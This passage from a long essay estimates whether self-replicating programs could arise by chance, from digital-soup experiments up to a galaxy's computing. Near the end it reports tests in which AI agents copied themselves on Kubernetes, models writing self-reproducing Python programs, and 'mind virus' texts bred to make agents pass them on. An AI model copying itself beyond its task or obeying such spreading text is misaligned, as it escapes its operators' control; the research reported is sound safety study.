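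dm/dt ∝ m^((D−1)/D), which gives m^(1/D) ∝ t.

The patch's radius grows at a constant speed, so the time to fill a D-dimensional lattice of N places is proportional to N^(1/D), which is √N on a square lattice and the cube root of N on a cubic one. Paley and colleagues count time in single replacements, so their formulas have an extra factor of N. In simulations with about 250,000 individuals, they measured how the size of the patch's edge scales with the size of the patch. The exponent was 0.50 to 0.51 on square lattices, where theory gives 0.5, and 0.68 to 0.70 on cubic ones, where theory gives 0.67. The chance that the new type eventually takes over was the same for all these layouts.

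The constant speed also holds for self-replicating code. Chu and Adami, in *Propagation of Information in Populations of Self-Replicating Code*, used sanda, a variant of Avida built for large populations. They filled a grid with one program, placed a single faster-copying program in it, and watched a roughly circular wave spread outwards. Its speed was

v = 2√(D(f_c − f_b)),

where f_c and f_b are the copying rates of the newcomer and the resident, and D here is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly a lineage drifts across the grid. The measurements matched the formula without any fitted parameters. Copying errors slowed the wave, and a newcomer that copied no faster than the resident only drifted at random.

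In a very large medium, a replicator spreads much faster through a mixed soup than across a grid. In a mixed soup of a trillion tapes, a replicator growing by 11% per epoch would take over in about 260 epochs. On a square grid of the same size, with a million tapes on each side, a replicator spreading one tape per epoch would need half a million epochs to get from the centre to the edges.

A single wave would rarely cross such a grid without meeting another. The 2024 takeover rate corresponds to a rate λ of about 2.4 successful replicators per 10 billion tapes per epoch. If each one starts a wave that moves one tape per epoch, the average number of waves that have reached a given place by time t is λπt³/3. This average passes 1 after about 1,600 epochs, when a wave covers about 8 million tapes. A grid much larger than that would therefore fill with separate lineages in a few thousand epochs,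 whatever its size.

The separation can last. Chu and Adami compared the time a wave takes to cross half the grid with the average wait until a non-lethal mutation occurs somewhere on it. With N places a distance a apart, and a rate R of such mutations per place, the crossing takes about a√N/(2v) and the wait is 1/(RN). The crossing takes longer if

N > (2v/(Ra))^(2/3).

Above that size, new variants arise faster than old ones can spread, and the population splits into regions that never come into contact. A large medium could so contain many lineages that evolve independently.

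When replicators compete, the first to appear may not be the one that lasts. In each of 200 runs, C G and colleagues put ten copies of each of the 914 shortest Avida replicators into one population and let them compete. In 131 of the runs (about 65%), the eventual winner descended from one of the three replicators that copied themselves fastest. If replicators appear only rarely, however, the first one to survive has no rivals, and what follows depends on how well it can evolve.

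### Which replicators can evolve?

Evolvability is the ability of a replicator's lineage to produce changed copies that still replicate and can improve. Some replicators might lack it because any change would be fatal. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, tested this with the 170 replicators found among 3 billion random Avida programs of lengths 8, 15 and 30.

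LaBar and colleagues started ten populations from each replicator, each with up to 3,600 programs, and let them evolve for 1,000 generations. Programs could gain an advantage only by copying faster. Most replicators more than doubled their copying rate, and the researchers called the 3% or so that did not "sterile". The word is a little strong, because a replicator that improved by 80% would also count as sterile, and one that already copied efficiently had less room to improve.

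They also rewarded the 58 replicators of length 15 for performing nine logical operations on numbers, over 10,000 generations. Each of the 58 evolved at least one operation in at least one of its ten populations. The hand-written program that usually starts Avida experiments did worst, evolving operations in only one of its ten populations.

Many of these programs did not copy themselves exactly, and none of those of length 15 or 30 did, even with mutation turned off. LaBar and colleagues call such programs proto-replicators because their faulty copies can include an exact replicator, which then founds the lineage. Counting only exact replicators would therefore understate the number of possible starting points for evolution.

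Replicators that can evolve do not all evolve equally well. The two families among the 914 shortest are called fg and hc, after pairs of instructions they contain. C G and colleagues evolved each program in ten populations, with rewards for the nine logical operations. Almost all improved, but the fg programs improved more and grew longer, and only they evolved any of the operations. (The paper's discussion puts this more cautiously, saying that hc programs failed to evolve them in most populations.)

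In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015) found a trade-off instead. Among programs of 15 instructions, they found 62 replicators of the hc family, 12 of the fg family and one mixture of the two. The hc programs were better at evolving faster copying, while the fg programs were better at evolving new operations.

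The way each family copies itself explains the difference. If a program's copying loop has L instructions, of which V do the copying, the fastest hc programs reproduce in

15 − L + 15L/V

steps. The fg programs need 15L more, because they first run the loop 15 times just to move their heads into place. With a five-instruction loop containing one copy instruction, that is 85 steps against 160. Adding a second copy instruction to the loop cuts the hc program's time to 54 steps, but the fg program's only to 144. The fg loop is also harder to extend, since instructions at its end fix its length and a longer loop takes at least two changes.

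Evolution therefore gave hc programs better copying machinery, which used up the instructions needed for new operations. LaBar and colleagues tested this by first evolving every replicator for speed and only then rewarding new operations. The number of hc replicators that evolved any operation fell from 26 to 7 of 62, while 10 of the 12 fg replicators did so in both experiments. When C G and colleagues later let programs grow, the trade-off between copying and new operations did not appear, so it seems to depend on limited space in the program.

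### The succession in the Z80 soups

Space is also short in the 32-byte tapes of Cicala and colleagues, where programs that evaluate polynomials get more interactions. Stack copiers, which fill the whole tape, spread first. They overwrote programs that had begun to solve polynomials, so the number that the population could solve fell. Compact copiers that use the block-copy instruction LDIR then replaced the stack copiers, and the number recovered and kept rising. Compact copiers also replaced stack copiers in the 2024 experiments, which used 16-byte programs and no tasks.

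Stack copiers may have an early advantage because they damage themselves less when they are on the right. If the program on the left leaves the stack pointer alone, a stack copier on the right rewrites its own two bytes unchanged, then continues copying down into its neighbour. An LDIR copier in that position can overwrite its own code with its neighbour's, as the BFF palindrome does. Among random programs, the stack copier should therefore lose fewer of its first copies. Once replicators fill the soup, the program on the left nearly always overwrites the one on the right, and this advantage disappears. This explanation is based only on tracing the instructions, and Cicala and colleagues offer a different one for what happened next.

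The paper attributes the rise of the LDIR copiers to the tasks and to robustness, since these copiers withstand random changes better than the other types. Over 100 runs without the tasks, in which every program interacted whenever it was paired, LDIR copiers still took over, but more slowly. The tasks speed up the change because an LDIR copier has 28 spare bytes in which code for solving polynomials can accumulate, and a program that solves its polynomial copies itself more often.

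Noise breaks a smaller share of LDIR copiers than of stack copiers, and this alone gives LDIR copiers a steady advantage of up to 1.4% per epoch. In a well-mixed population of 16,384 programs, the size of one of the 32 areas, a 1.4% advantage would take an LDIR copier from a single copy to dominance in about 700 epochs. It would take longer on a grid, where copiers spread as a wave that moves slowly when their advantage is small.

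This account fits the control experiment without LDIR less well. The 11-byte copiers there consistently replaced the stack copiers when there were tasks, but without tasks the replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs. Noise breaks only about 0.5% of these copiers per epoch, which gives them a lead of about 1%, only slightly less than the LDIR copiers' lead. If robustness were all that mattered, they should have taken over within a few thousand epochs of appearing. Either working 11-byte copiers rarely arose, or they had some other handicap in competition. The robustness tests cannot distinguish these explanations, because each replicator ran beside a blank tape and never against a rival.

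Once compact copiers were established, their spare bytes could evolve quite elaborate behaviour. In some runs, Cicala and colleagues reduced a program's chance to interact if it took many steps to solve its polynomial. Most populations evolved programs that halted as soon as they had the answer. A minority evolved programs that halted only if one of the processor's registers was not zero. During the test, that register holds the input, which is usually not zero, but during an interaction it always starts at zero. These programs therefore saved steps in the test and still copied themselves in interactions.

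Carrying their own copying code still held the programs back. In another control, the computer did the copying, so the whole tape was free for computation and every copy was exact. Programs copied this way solved more of the harder polynomials than the self-replicators did.

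## What do the experiments predict when scaled to the computing of a galaxy?

Predicting whether a self-replicating program would appear by chance in a civilisation's computers requires estimating how many random programs the galaxy's energy can test and how much information a replicator must contain. Physics sets a usable limit on the number of tests. The experiments measure the information content for only a few small languages, and most of the uncertainty is in that quantity.

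### The energy cost of erasing a bit

A computer erases a bit when it sets a memory cell to a known value and keeps no record of what was there before. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that this always costs energy. Erasing N random bits lowers the memory's entropy by Nk ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin). The second law of thermodynamics then requires the entropy of something else to rise by at least as much. If that something is an environment at temperature T, the rise takes heat equal to T times the entropy, so the minimum energy per bit is

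E = kT ln 2.

For heat released into empty space today, T is about 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The limit is then 2.6 × 10^−23 joules per bit, about 1/110 of its value at room temperature.

A computer need not erase bits at every step. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes how to avoid most of the energy use of erasure. The machine stores all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs its steps backwards until the memory is as it was at the start. This way, it uses energy only to set up the input and write the output. A civilisation still has to erase some bits, because it must clear new memory and correct errors.

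### Published estimates

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* gives the largest published figure, a limit of about 10^120 operations by the whole universe since the Big Bang. Under the Margolus–Levitin theorem of quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The energy of the matter in the universe is roughly ρc^5t^3, where ρ is its density, c the speed of light and t the universe's age. Multiplying the maximum rate by the age gives about ρc^5t^4/ħ, or 10^120 operations. A computer must have this energy but need not use it up, so the figure can be far higher than any count of bit erasures.

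For comparison, Lloyd estimated that all the computers people had built by 2001 had performed at most about 10^31 operations. He deliberately overestimated, assuming a billion computers that each did 100,000 operations per clock cycle.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers a civilisation that expands to every star it can reach and surrounds each one with solar collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. If its computers run close to the Landauer limit for as long as a typical star shines, it can perform about 10^85 operations. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, equates this to 10^58 emulated human lives. Bostrom regards the figure as a lower bound, since reversible computing or other energy sources could increase it.

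Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that turns the matter of a supercluster of galaxies into energy after the universe has cooled. They give three totals, depending on how slowly it spends the energy:

- If it spends everything within the 10^33 years before protons might decay, its computers run at about 8 millionths of a kelvin and perform 10^80 erasures.
- At 10^−8 kelvin, which the paper considers more realistic, they perform 10^93.
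- Near 10^−30 kelvin, the lowest temperature the background will reach, they perform 10^115, with a wait of 100 quadrillion years at each erasure.

The figure of 10^80 looks like a slip. The paper's power, duration and temperature for that case give about 2.5 × 10^90 erasures, and the same formula reproduces the other two totals.

These totals are so large because erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder universe, which is why Sandberg and colleagues expect civilisations to wait. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no reason to wait yet. The universe is full of matter that has not reached equilibrium and can absorb entropy, and each bit of this capacity can be used to erase one bit of memory at any background temperature. Waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter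 it can reach and used up this capacity. Even then, Bennett and colleagues are unsure whether waiting would help in a more realistic model of the cosmos.

For starlight released into today's sky, counting energy and counting entropy give nearly the same limit on computation. Energy E can raise the entropy of a background at temperature T by at most E/T, which is also the limit given by the Landauer formula.

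### How many programs could the Milky Way test?

The stars of the Milky Way emit about 10^37 watts in total. Over 10 billion years, or 3.2 × 10^17 seconds, that comes to 3.2 × 10^54 joules. Dividing by 2.6 × 10^−23 joules per bit gives about 10^77 erasures.

A second estimate of the energy agrees with the first to within a factor of two. Sandberg and colleagues' formula implies that a star like the Sun radiates about 0.07% of its mass over its life, or 1.2 × 10^44 joules. At that rate, the Milky Way's roughly 50 billion solar masses of stars would release about 6 × 10^54 joules.

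Assuming a temperature of 2.7 kelvin is optimistic. To radiate 10^37 watts at that temperature, a civilisation would need a surface of about 3 × 10^42 square metres, roughly the area of a sphere enclosing the whole galaxy. A surface as cold as the sky would also lose no net heat. At 30 kelvin, the civilisation would need less than a ten-thousandth of that area, but could do only one-eleventh as many erasures.

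The number of bit erasures needed to test a program is a guess. A BFF run reads at most 8,192 characters. If the machine erases about 1,000 bits per character, a full run takes around 8 million erasures, or roughly 10^7. That is probably too high for most random programs, which stop much sooner. At 10^7 erasures per trial, 10^77 erasures would allow 10^70 trials.

### How much information could those trials find?

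A random program replicates with probability 2^(−I), where I is the information content of replicators in bits. In n trials, the expected number of replicators is n × 2^(−I), which equals 1 when

I = log₂ n.

This value is roughly the most bits a replicator can need and still be likely to turn up in blind sampling. The chance of finding at least one replicator that needs I bits among n random programs is 1 − exp(−n × 2^(−I)), which is about 63% at this value. If the replicator needs ten bits fewer, about 1,000 should turn up. If it needs ten bits more, the chance of finding any is about one in 1,000.

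With 10^70 trials, the limit on information content is about 233 bits. A laboratory search of a billion programs can reach 30 bits, and the complete count of 5.43 trillion Avida programs corresponds to 42 bits. The galaxy allows nearly 10^60 times as many trials, but these reach only about six to eight times as much information.

Adami and LaBar estimate that random typing could not produce the first 30 characters of Hamlet's soliloquy within the age of the universe. A galaxy making 10^70 attempts would type them more than 10^27 times, but it would probably get no further than the first 49 characters, because each extra letter makes success 26 times less likely.

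The table applies the same calculation to the published estimates, at 10^7 operations or erasures per trial.

| Computing available | Operations or erasures | Trials | Limit of blind sampling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computers up to 2001 | 10^31 | 10^24 | 80 |
| Milky Way's starlight for 10 billion years | 10^77 | 10^70 | 233 |
| All reachable stars | 10^85 | 10^78 | 259 |
| Supercluster, spent within 10^33 years | 10^90 | 10^83 | 276 |
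| Supercluster at 10^−8 kelvin | 10^93 | 10^86 | 286 |
| Supercluster near 10^−30 kelvin | 10^115 | 10^108 | 359 |
| Whole universe since the Big Bang | 10^120 | 10^113 | 375 |

The 25-byte RSUBLEQ4 replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote contains at most 200 bits, so 10^70 random programs should include about 6 billion copies of its code. Their 60-byte SUBLEQ program contains at most 480 bits. If every bit has to be right, the chance of finding it among 10^70 random programs is about 3 in 10^75, and all the operations in the history of the universe would not be enough to find it.

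However, counting every byte can greatly overstate the information a replicator needs, as it did in Avida. A galaxy's computing could produce the 60-byte SUBLEQ replicator by chance if no more than 232 of its 480 bits are essential, and the experiments are consistent with almost any value between about 33 and 480 bits.

The limit on how much information random sampling can find applies only to the first replicator. Adami and LaBar estimate that the human genome contains at most about half a billion bits of information, far more than that limit, but evolution accumulated nearly all of it after replication began.

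### Has anyone published such an extrapolation?

Nobody seems to have extrapolated from soup experiments to a civilisation's computers. The closest published work concerns the origin of life.

Totani (2019), in *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, estimates how large a universe must be for a self-replicating RNA molecule of a given minimum length to form by chance. RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, so each nucleotide carries at most two bits. Totani finds that the chance of life on a single Earth-like planet is close to 1 only if about 20 nucleotides (40 bits) are enough, but he expects replication to need at least 40 to 100 (80 to 200 bits). The observable universe has about 10^22 stars. If the early universe went through inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion, the whole universe probably has more than 10^100 stars like the Sun, enough for a replicator to form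 somewhere. That could explain why life exists, but it is little help in predicting what to expect in any particular galaxy.

In *IBRI Research Report #36* (1987), Newman asked how likely a self-reproducing structure was to form at random in the time and space available in the universe. Newman estimated a wait of 3 × 10^139 years for a cellular automaton designed by Christopher Langton. Byl then designed a simpler automaton of 12 cells that reproduces in 25 steps. Newman reports in *Automata and the Origin of Life* that Byl used Newman's estimates to calculate a wait of 5 × 10^−45 seconds for this automaton.

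The two waits differ by 191 powers of ten, although both calculations assume the same universe. A galaxy provides about 60 powers of ten more computing than a laboratory. At least for blind sampling, the choice of machine can therefore matter much more than the amount of computing.

### The share of computing that resembles a soup

The 10^70 trials assume that the whole galaxy runs one enormous soup. A real civilisation would use most of its energy for something else. Let f be its soup-like share, meaning the fraction of its erasures that go into running programs whose bytes nobody chose, in memory where one program can overwrite another. The number of trials is then f × 10^70, and the limit in bits is

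I = 233 + log₂ f.

Each tenfold reduction in the share f lowers the limit by 3.3 bits. At f = 10^−10, the limit is about 199 bits, just short of the full count for the RSUBLEQ4 replicator. At f = 10^−40, it is 100 bits.

If replicators are as common as in BFF, where Knierim and colleagues found one per 29 million random tapes, the expected number reaches 1 at a far smaller share, with f about 3 × 10^−63. That is 3 × 10^14 erasures in the whole history of the galaxy, which would take less than a hundred-millionth of a joule at the Landauer limit.

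Existing computers offer a rough check on how small the soup-like share of computing might be. By Lloyd's estimate, the computers built up to 2001 could have performed 10^24 trials if all their work had been soup-like. If replicators in their instruction sets needed 35 bits and none ever arose by chance, the soup-like share was probably no higher than about 3 in 10^14. With the same share, a galaxy's computing could still produce replicators needing up to 188 bits by chance. The amount of computing per trial cancels out of this result, as long as it is the same in both cases.

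This check is weak evidence, because nobody was looking for such replicators and a lone one could easily have vanished unnoticed. It also sets only an upper bound. If designed computers never let unchosen bytes run as programs, the share is zero and no amount of computing would produce a replicator.

### Are the trials independent?

Running the same program a million times counts as one trial, or a few if its neighbours differ. Designed computing constantly reruns the same programs. If programs ran a million times on average before changing, the galaxy's number of distinct trials would fall by a factor of a million, or 20 bits. Random 64-byte tapes would almost never repeat in 10^70 draws, because about 10^154 are possible. At 29 bytes or fewer, the galaxy could test every possible program.

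The number of different tapes the galaxy could try also depends on the source of the random bytes. Computers usually get them from a pseudo-random generator, a formula whose output looks random but depends entirely on its internal state. A generator with 64 bits of state has only 1.8 × 10^19 possible states, so it cannot supply 10^70 different tapes however long it runs. A civilisation would need generators with at least 233 bits of state, or a physical source of noise, to produce that many.

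Programs in a soup are also partly copies of one another. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tagged all 8.4 million bytes of a soup, the number of distinct tags fell to about 3 million even without a takeover, because accidental copying overwrote some bytes with copies of others. The effect on the search is probably modest. In Knierim and colleagues' random walk, where each round replaced only one byte in 100, the search needed 15 times as many programs as fresh sampling did, a difference of about 4 bits.

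Soups in different parts of the Milky Way would run independently for a long time, because a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

Independent trials need not draw bytes uniformly, and unequal byte frequencies could change the answer more than the galaxy's size does. A uniform source supplies any given byte value once in 256 draws on average. If the source supplied each value that the 60-byte SUBLEQ program needs about once in 15 draws, the program's 480 bits would shrink to 234, right at the galaxy's limit. That reduction of 246 bits is larger than the roughly 190 bits that the galaxy adds to the largest laboratory count. Halving the frequency of each needed value would instead add 60 bits.

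### Does the hazard stay constant?

The longest BFF runs of 2024 lasted 16,000 epochs, and nobody knows how a soup would behave over billions of years. Even short runs show signs of change. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured how much structure a soup contained beyond what its byte frequencies explained. On average, this structure rose over the first 1,000 epochs and then fell, but the bytes did not return to their original distribution.

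A declining hazard would matter less than one might expect. If soups could produce replicators only in the first minute of the galaxy's 10 billion years of computing, the number of trials would fall by a factor of 5 × 10^15, or 52 bits, leaving 181 bits.

The assumption of a constant hazard fails in a different way for replicators that need little information. The galaxy would perform about 3 × 10^52 trials per second, which gives an average wait of about 10^−45 seconds for a BFF replicator. This is too short for any program to run. The first batch of programs would contain an enormous number of replicators, so the real wait would be the time one program takes to run.

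### Would the galaxy's computers use a language like these?

BFF, Forth and the Z80 have short instructions and tiny memories, and much of the information in a replicator goes into instructions and addresses. Only seven fully specified 32-bit instructions fit in 233 bits, and three fully specified 64-bit addresses would use 192 bits. Many different instructions and addresses would probably work equally well, so real replicators may need fewer bits, but nobody has measured how many.

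For their experiments, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also chose languages they hoped would produce replicators, and they changed the settings of some until replicators appeared. They say there is no general theory yet of which languages and environments allow replicators to emerge. We therefore can't use the share of languages that produced replicators to estimate how common such languages are.

Blind sampling in a laboratory can find only replicators that need about 42 bits or fewer. Replicators that need between 42 and 233 bits could be common across many languages without having appeared in an experiment. Hand-written programs are better evidence for that range. If someone writes a replicator of 29 bytes or fewer that works whatever the rest of its tape contains, random sampling on a galactic scale would probably find one in that language too. The hand-written RSUBLEQ4 replicator appears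 to meet this condition, although no replicator arose by chance in that language.

### How far could reversible computing raise the limit?

Reversible computers could run many more operations for the same energy. Bennett and colleagues point out a cost that remains. Driving a computation forward at a finite speed creates friction, which costs less per operation the more slowly the computer runs. Running slowly also leaves more time for errors, and correcting them takes erasures. If an operation takes time t, friction costs a/t and errors cost bt, for constants a and b that depend on the hardware. The total is lowest at

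t = √(a/b),

where it equals 2√(ab). Better hardware lowers this minimum but never brings it to zero.

If a civilisation tested each 64-byte program reversibly and then erased only its 512 bits to make room for the next, the galaxy's starlight would power about 2 × 10^74 trials, and the limit would rise to 247 bits. However, a BFF replicator spreads by overwriting its neighbour, which destroys up to 512 bits each time. A fully reversible machine would therefore have to keep a record of everything the replicator overwrote or give it blank memory to copy into.

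The theorem that Lloyd used limits the speed of any computer. If all of the Milky Way's ordinary matter, about 10^41 kilograms, computed at the maximum speed for 10 billion years without losing energy, it could perform about 10^109 operations. At 10^7 operations per trial, the limit would be 340 bits, still well short of 480 bits.

### How large an error could the estimate absorb?

The estimate of 10^70 trials could easily be wrong by many powers of ten. If it is 30 powers of ten too high, because each test takes more computing, programs repeat, or only a small share of the computing resembles a soup, the limit falls to 133 bits. The replicators in Avida and BFF whose information content has been measured need 23 to 28 bits, so they would still appear easily in similar languages. If the estimate is 30 powers of ten too low, the limit rises to 332 bits, and a replicator that really needed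 480 bits would still be very unlikely to appear.

The prediction for the RSUBLEQ4 program is less secure. If the program needs all 200 of its bits, it would be unlikely to appear by chance if the estimated number of trials were more than about 10^10 times too high.

If only one chance replicator in a billion survived and spread, a replicator would have to need 30 fewer bits to be likely to take over than to be likely to appear. Even so, if the whole galaxy were a soup, replicators like those in BFF would have more than 170 bits to spare.

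Predictions of how many replicators would appear, or how soon, are far less reliable. A ten-bit error in a replicator's information content changes the expected number a thousandfold, and nobody knows that content to within 100 bits for the computers of a galactic civilisation.

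## Do designed computers supply what a chance replicator needs?

The share of a civilisation's computing that resembles a soup depends on how often its machines recreate the experimenters' conditions, most of which are rare on ordinary computers.

| What a soup supplies | On ordinary computers |
|---|---|
| A varied stock of random programs | Common as data, rare as programs |
| Code in memory that programs can rewrite | Rare for machine code, common for scripts |
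| Byte strings that run whatever they contain | Rare |
| Write access to a neighbour's memory | Absent between separate programs unless something fails |
| Repeated running of newly written code | Rare |
| Room for copies | Common |

### From the soup to an ordinary computer

Designed computers hold the right bytes for a replicator far more often than they run those bytes as a program. Encrypted and well-compressed files are common on ordinary computers, and their bytes look almost exactly like random noise. A terabyte of encrypted data, cut into 64-byte tapes, makes about 16 billion tapes. At one replicator per 29 million tapes, about 540 of them would be BFF replicators. They do nothing, because no computer runs encrypted data as BFF programs.

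Soups do not separate code from data, but ordinary computers often do. Since the mid-2000s, the common operating systems have been able to mark each block of memory as writable or executable but not both, so that the processor will not run bytes that a program has just written. Some software needs exceptions, such as web browsers, which translate the scripts on a page into machine code as the scripts run. The rule also covers only machine code. A script in a language like Python is data to the processor and is run by another program that reads it, so any program that can write a text file can write a script.

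Soups are also unusually good at running random code without crashing. In BFF, 246 of the 256 byte values do nothing, and the Z80 emulators wrapped every address back onto the tape, so no program could try to access memory that did not exist. An ordinary operating system usually ends a program that does this. If a program has a gigabyte of writable memory, only about one random 64-bit address in 17 billion falls inside it. Random code fails less often when the registers already hold valid addresses, but it still usually fails quickly.

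Some systems check a program before it starts. Java and WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in browsers, reject code whose instructions are inconsistent with one another. iPhones normally run machine code only if it carries a valid digital signature. The signature typically covers a 256-bit summary of the program, and a randomly altered program has one chance in 2^256 of producing the same summary. The check therefore adds 256 bits to what a chance replicator needs, more than the 233 bits that a search powered by the galaxy's starlight could cover. But an exact copy of a signed program is still signed, and the signature does not cover scripts that the program later interprets.

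An operating system also gives each running program its own memory and normally stops other programs from writing to it. This alone doesn't prevent replication, because programs multiplied in Tierra under the same rule. Ray (1991) explains in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that each Tierran program had the exclusive right to write in its own block of memory, which he compared to a cell with a membrane. The programs could still replicate because Tierra's operating system gave them new blocks on request.

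Ordinary operating systems offer similar services. On Linux, a program can duplicate itself with a single request, known as "fork". On common PC processors, a loop that does nothing else, which programmers call a fork bomb, fits in about seven bytes. It is a trivial replicator, since the operating system does all the copying, but each copy makes more. It needs at most 56 bits, so about 7 × 10^16 random programs should include one. By Lloyd's estimate, the computers built up to 2001 could have run 10 million times that many programs.

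The copies start running at once, but they exist only in memory and vanish when the machine restarts. The operating system can also limit their number. A more durable replicator would have to write itself to a file and arrange for something to start it. A new file on an ordinary computer does nothing until a person, a scheduled task or another program runs it, whereas every tape in a soup gets run.

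### Purposeful programs are not random trials

If seven bytes are enough to replicate on Linux, the main reason such programs do not keep appearing by chance must be that computers hardly ever run random bytes. This is also the best argument against scaling up from the soups. The estimate of 10^70 trials divides the galaxy's erasures by the cost of a trial, as if each trial were a fresh random draw. For designed programs, the expected number of replicators is instead

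p₁ + p₂ + … + p_m,

where m is the number of different programs that ever run and p_i is the chance that whatever produced program i made it a replicator. Repeated runs add nothing to the sum, so a civilisation that spent most of its energy multiplying matrices would add only one term for the multiplication routine. If the routine contains no way to make or start a copy, its p is zero.

Designers also remove replicators they did not intend. A program that copies itself uses up memory and processor time, so testers tend to notice it and treat it as a fault.

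The history of computing fits this argument. Ray's examples of real self-replicating code were all written by people: computer viruses, worms and the programs of Core War, a game in which programs compete for a computer's memory. Ray added that they could replicate but "fortunately, not" evolve.

The total amount of computing is therefore the wrong number to multiply by. But the sum could still be large if a civilisation produces many different programs without checking them, or if ordinary programs are already close to being replicators.

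### Copying code in ordinary software

Some designed computers may come close. In Avida, drawing instructions at the frequencies found in known replicators made replicators about 250 times more common, and real software contains many of the parts a replicator needs. PC processors have a two-byte instruction that does much the same job as the Z80's LDIR. Most large programs copy blocks of memory, and many copy files or start other programs. Installers and update systems copy software to other machines and start it there. Such a tool would be a replicator if it included itself among the programs it installs, and administrators sometimes set tools up to do this.

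A random search is much more likely to find a replicator if it starts from a program only a few changes away from one. A one-megabyte program has 8 million bits, so there are about (8 million)^d / d! ways to change d of them. Making one particular change by chance takes about 23 bits of luck, making five takes 108, and making eleven takes 227. If all of the galaxy's 10^70 trials were random changes to this program, they could probably reach a replicator eleven particular changes away. Drawing the whole program at random would take 8 million bits of luck if every bit mattered. Testing a one-megabyte program would take more computation than testing a tape, but even a thousand times more would lower the limit by only ten bits.

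Having the right parts does not make a program easy to convert, though. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) shows how fragile ordinary code can be. It describes a 1,791-byte Python program that trains a small language model on the program's own text. The model then writes out the text, with occasional errors, and the surrounding software runs the result. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 had errors, and none of them could reproduce. One, for example, saved its model under a misspelt file name, so the surrounding software could not find it.

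The program tolerated some errors once Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores. One offspring with a changed comment passed the change on to all 20 of its own offspring.

The bias in ordinary software can also work against replication, because many programs have no code for starting another program. Nobody seems to have measured how often random changes to ordinary software produce a replicator, so it is unclear whether the copying routines or the brittleness matters more.

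### Evolutionary searches and simulated soups

A civilisation would also run programs that nobody wrote line by line. Engineers already use evolutionary searches, which change programs at random and keep the better ones. These searches produce an enormous variety of programs, but the programs usually don't have to copy themselves.

The Z80 experiments suggest that engineers would have little reason to make programs copy themselves, since programs solved more of the harder polynomials when the computer did the copying. With self-copying, however, Cicala and colleagues found that populations reached the same solution from a wider range of earlier solutions. This was not just a result of noisier copying, because raising the mutation rate when the computer did the copying did not produce the same variety. But Cicala and colleagues accept that this variety was not itself an advantage in solving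 the tasks.

People who study the origin of life do have a reason to let programs copy themselves. A BFF soup of the usual size produces a replicator in a few dozen epochs, so a civilisation would have chance replicators if even one laboratory ran such a soup. They would matter elsewhere only if they could leave the laboratory.

### Programs and text that machines write

Language models now write programs too, but each program takes far more computation than a soup trial. Producing a token (a word or part of one) takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter used. With 100 billion parameters in use, a 1,000-token program takes about 2 × 10^14 operations. Even if each operation requires only one erasure, that is 20 million times the 10^7 erasures allowed for a soup trial. If all the Milky Way's starlight went into writing such programs, it would produce about 5 × 10^62 of them, and the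 limit on blind sampling would fall from 233 bits to about 209.

But language models don't sample blindly, and one of them wrote the Python replicator, which takes up about 14,000 bits and is far too long for any blind search to find. Hintze then sent 34 models or versions of models, including the one that had written the replicator, a description of what the surrounding software does with a program, and asked each for a program that would reproduce there. Five of the nine leading models wrote one whose offspring also reproduced, as did two of the seven openly available models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 compressed models that Hintze ran locally succeeded.

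These replicators did not arise by chance, because the request specified what they had to do. But they show that a model trained on human code can produce in one conversation what random bytes would never produce. A civilisation that generates code on a large scale would need to know how often such a model writes replicators when nobody asks for them.

The closest evidence comes from tests of agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines and can start extra copies of it. The instructions did not mention replication, but heavy demand or a shortage of resources could give an agent a reason to copy itself. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports a similar test, in which several models showed clear signs of a higher risk of uncontrolled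 copying. Agents that reasoned explicitly before acting copied themselves less recklessly.

In these tests, existing software used a copying service that someone had provided, so we can learn little from the tests about how often a new replicator would appear. Such copies may also be unable to evolve. Hintze points out that a language model that copies its own file makes a perfect copy, which leaves no variation for selection to act on.

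The text that agents exchange is more like a soup than the programs they write are. A language model does not strictly separate instructions from data, so it can act on almost any text it reads. Agents write messages and files that other agents read, and some files last from one session to the next. A passage that gets agents to pass it on would be a replicator, and the model would do nearly all the copying.

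Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, bred such passages on purpose by having a language model revise candidate texts over several generations and keeping those that spread best. Some of the resulting texts spread among six agents that shared a coding project. Others passed along chains of up to ten steps, in which agents met briefly in pairs and kept only their files between sessions. In some chains, the text kept spreading just as well even as its original message faded.

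If an agent passes the text on with probability p each time it meets another, the text tends to spread exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/p others. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones, and that a brief warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the spread.

The experiments began with texts made to spread, much as Tierra began with a hand-written ancestor, so they don't show how long such a text would take to first appear by chance. A rough calculation suggests that the wait could be short. English carries about one bit of information per letter, so a particular 60-letter request to pass a message on would turn up about once in 2^60 passages of ordinary English of that length, compared with once in 2^480 passages of random bytes. Many other wordings would also work, which shortens the wait further. But a plain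 request might persuade few agents, and Papadopoulos and colleagues had to evolve their texts before the texts spread well.

Large populations of agents already exchange text. Moltbook is a social network whose users are all supposed to be language-model agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents, though Papadopoulos and colleagues put the peak number interacting in the tens of thousands. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found substantial templated and duplicated text in the posts.

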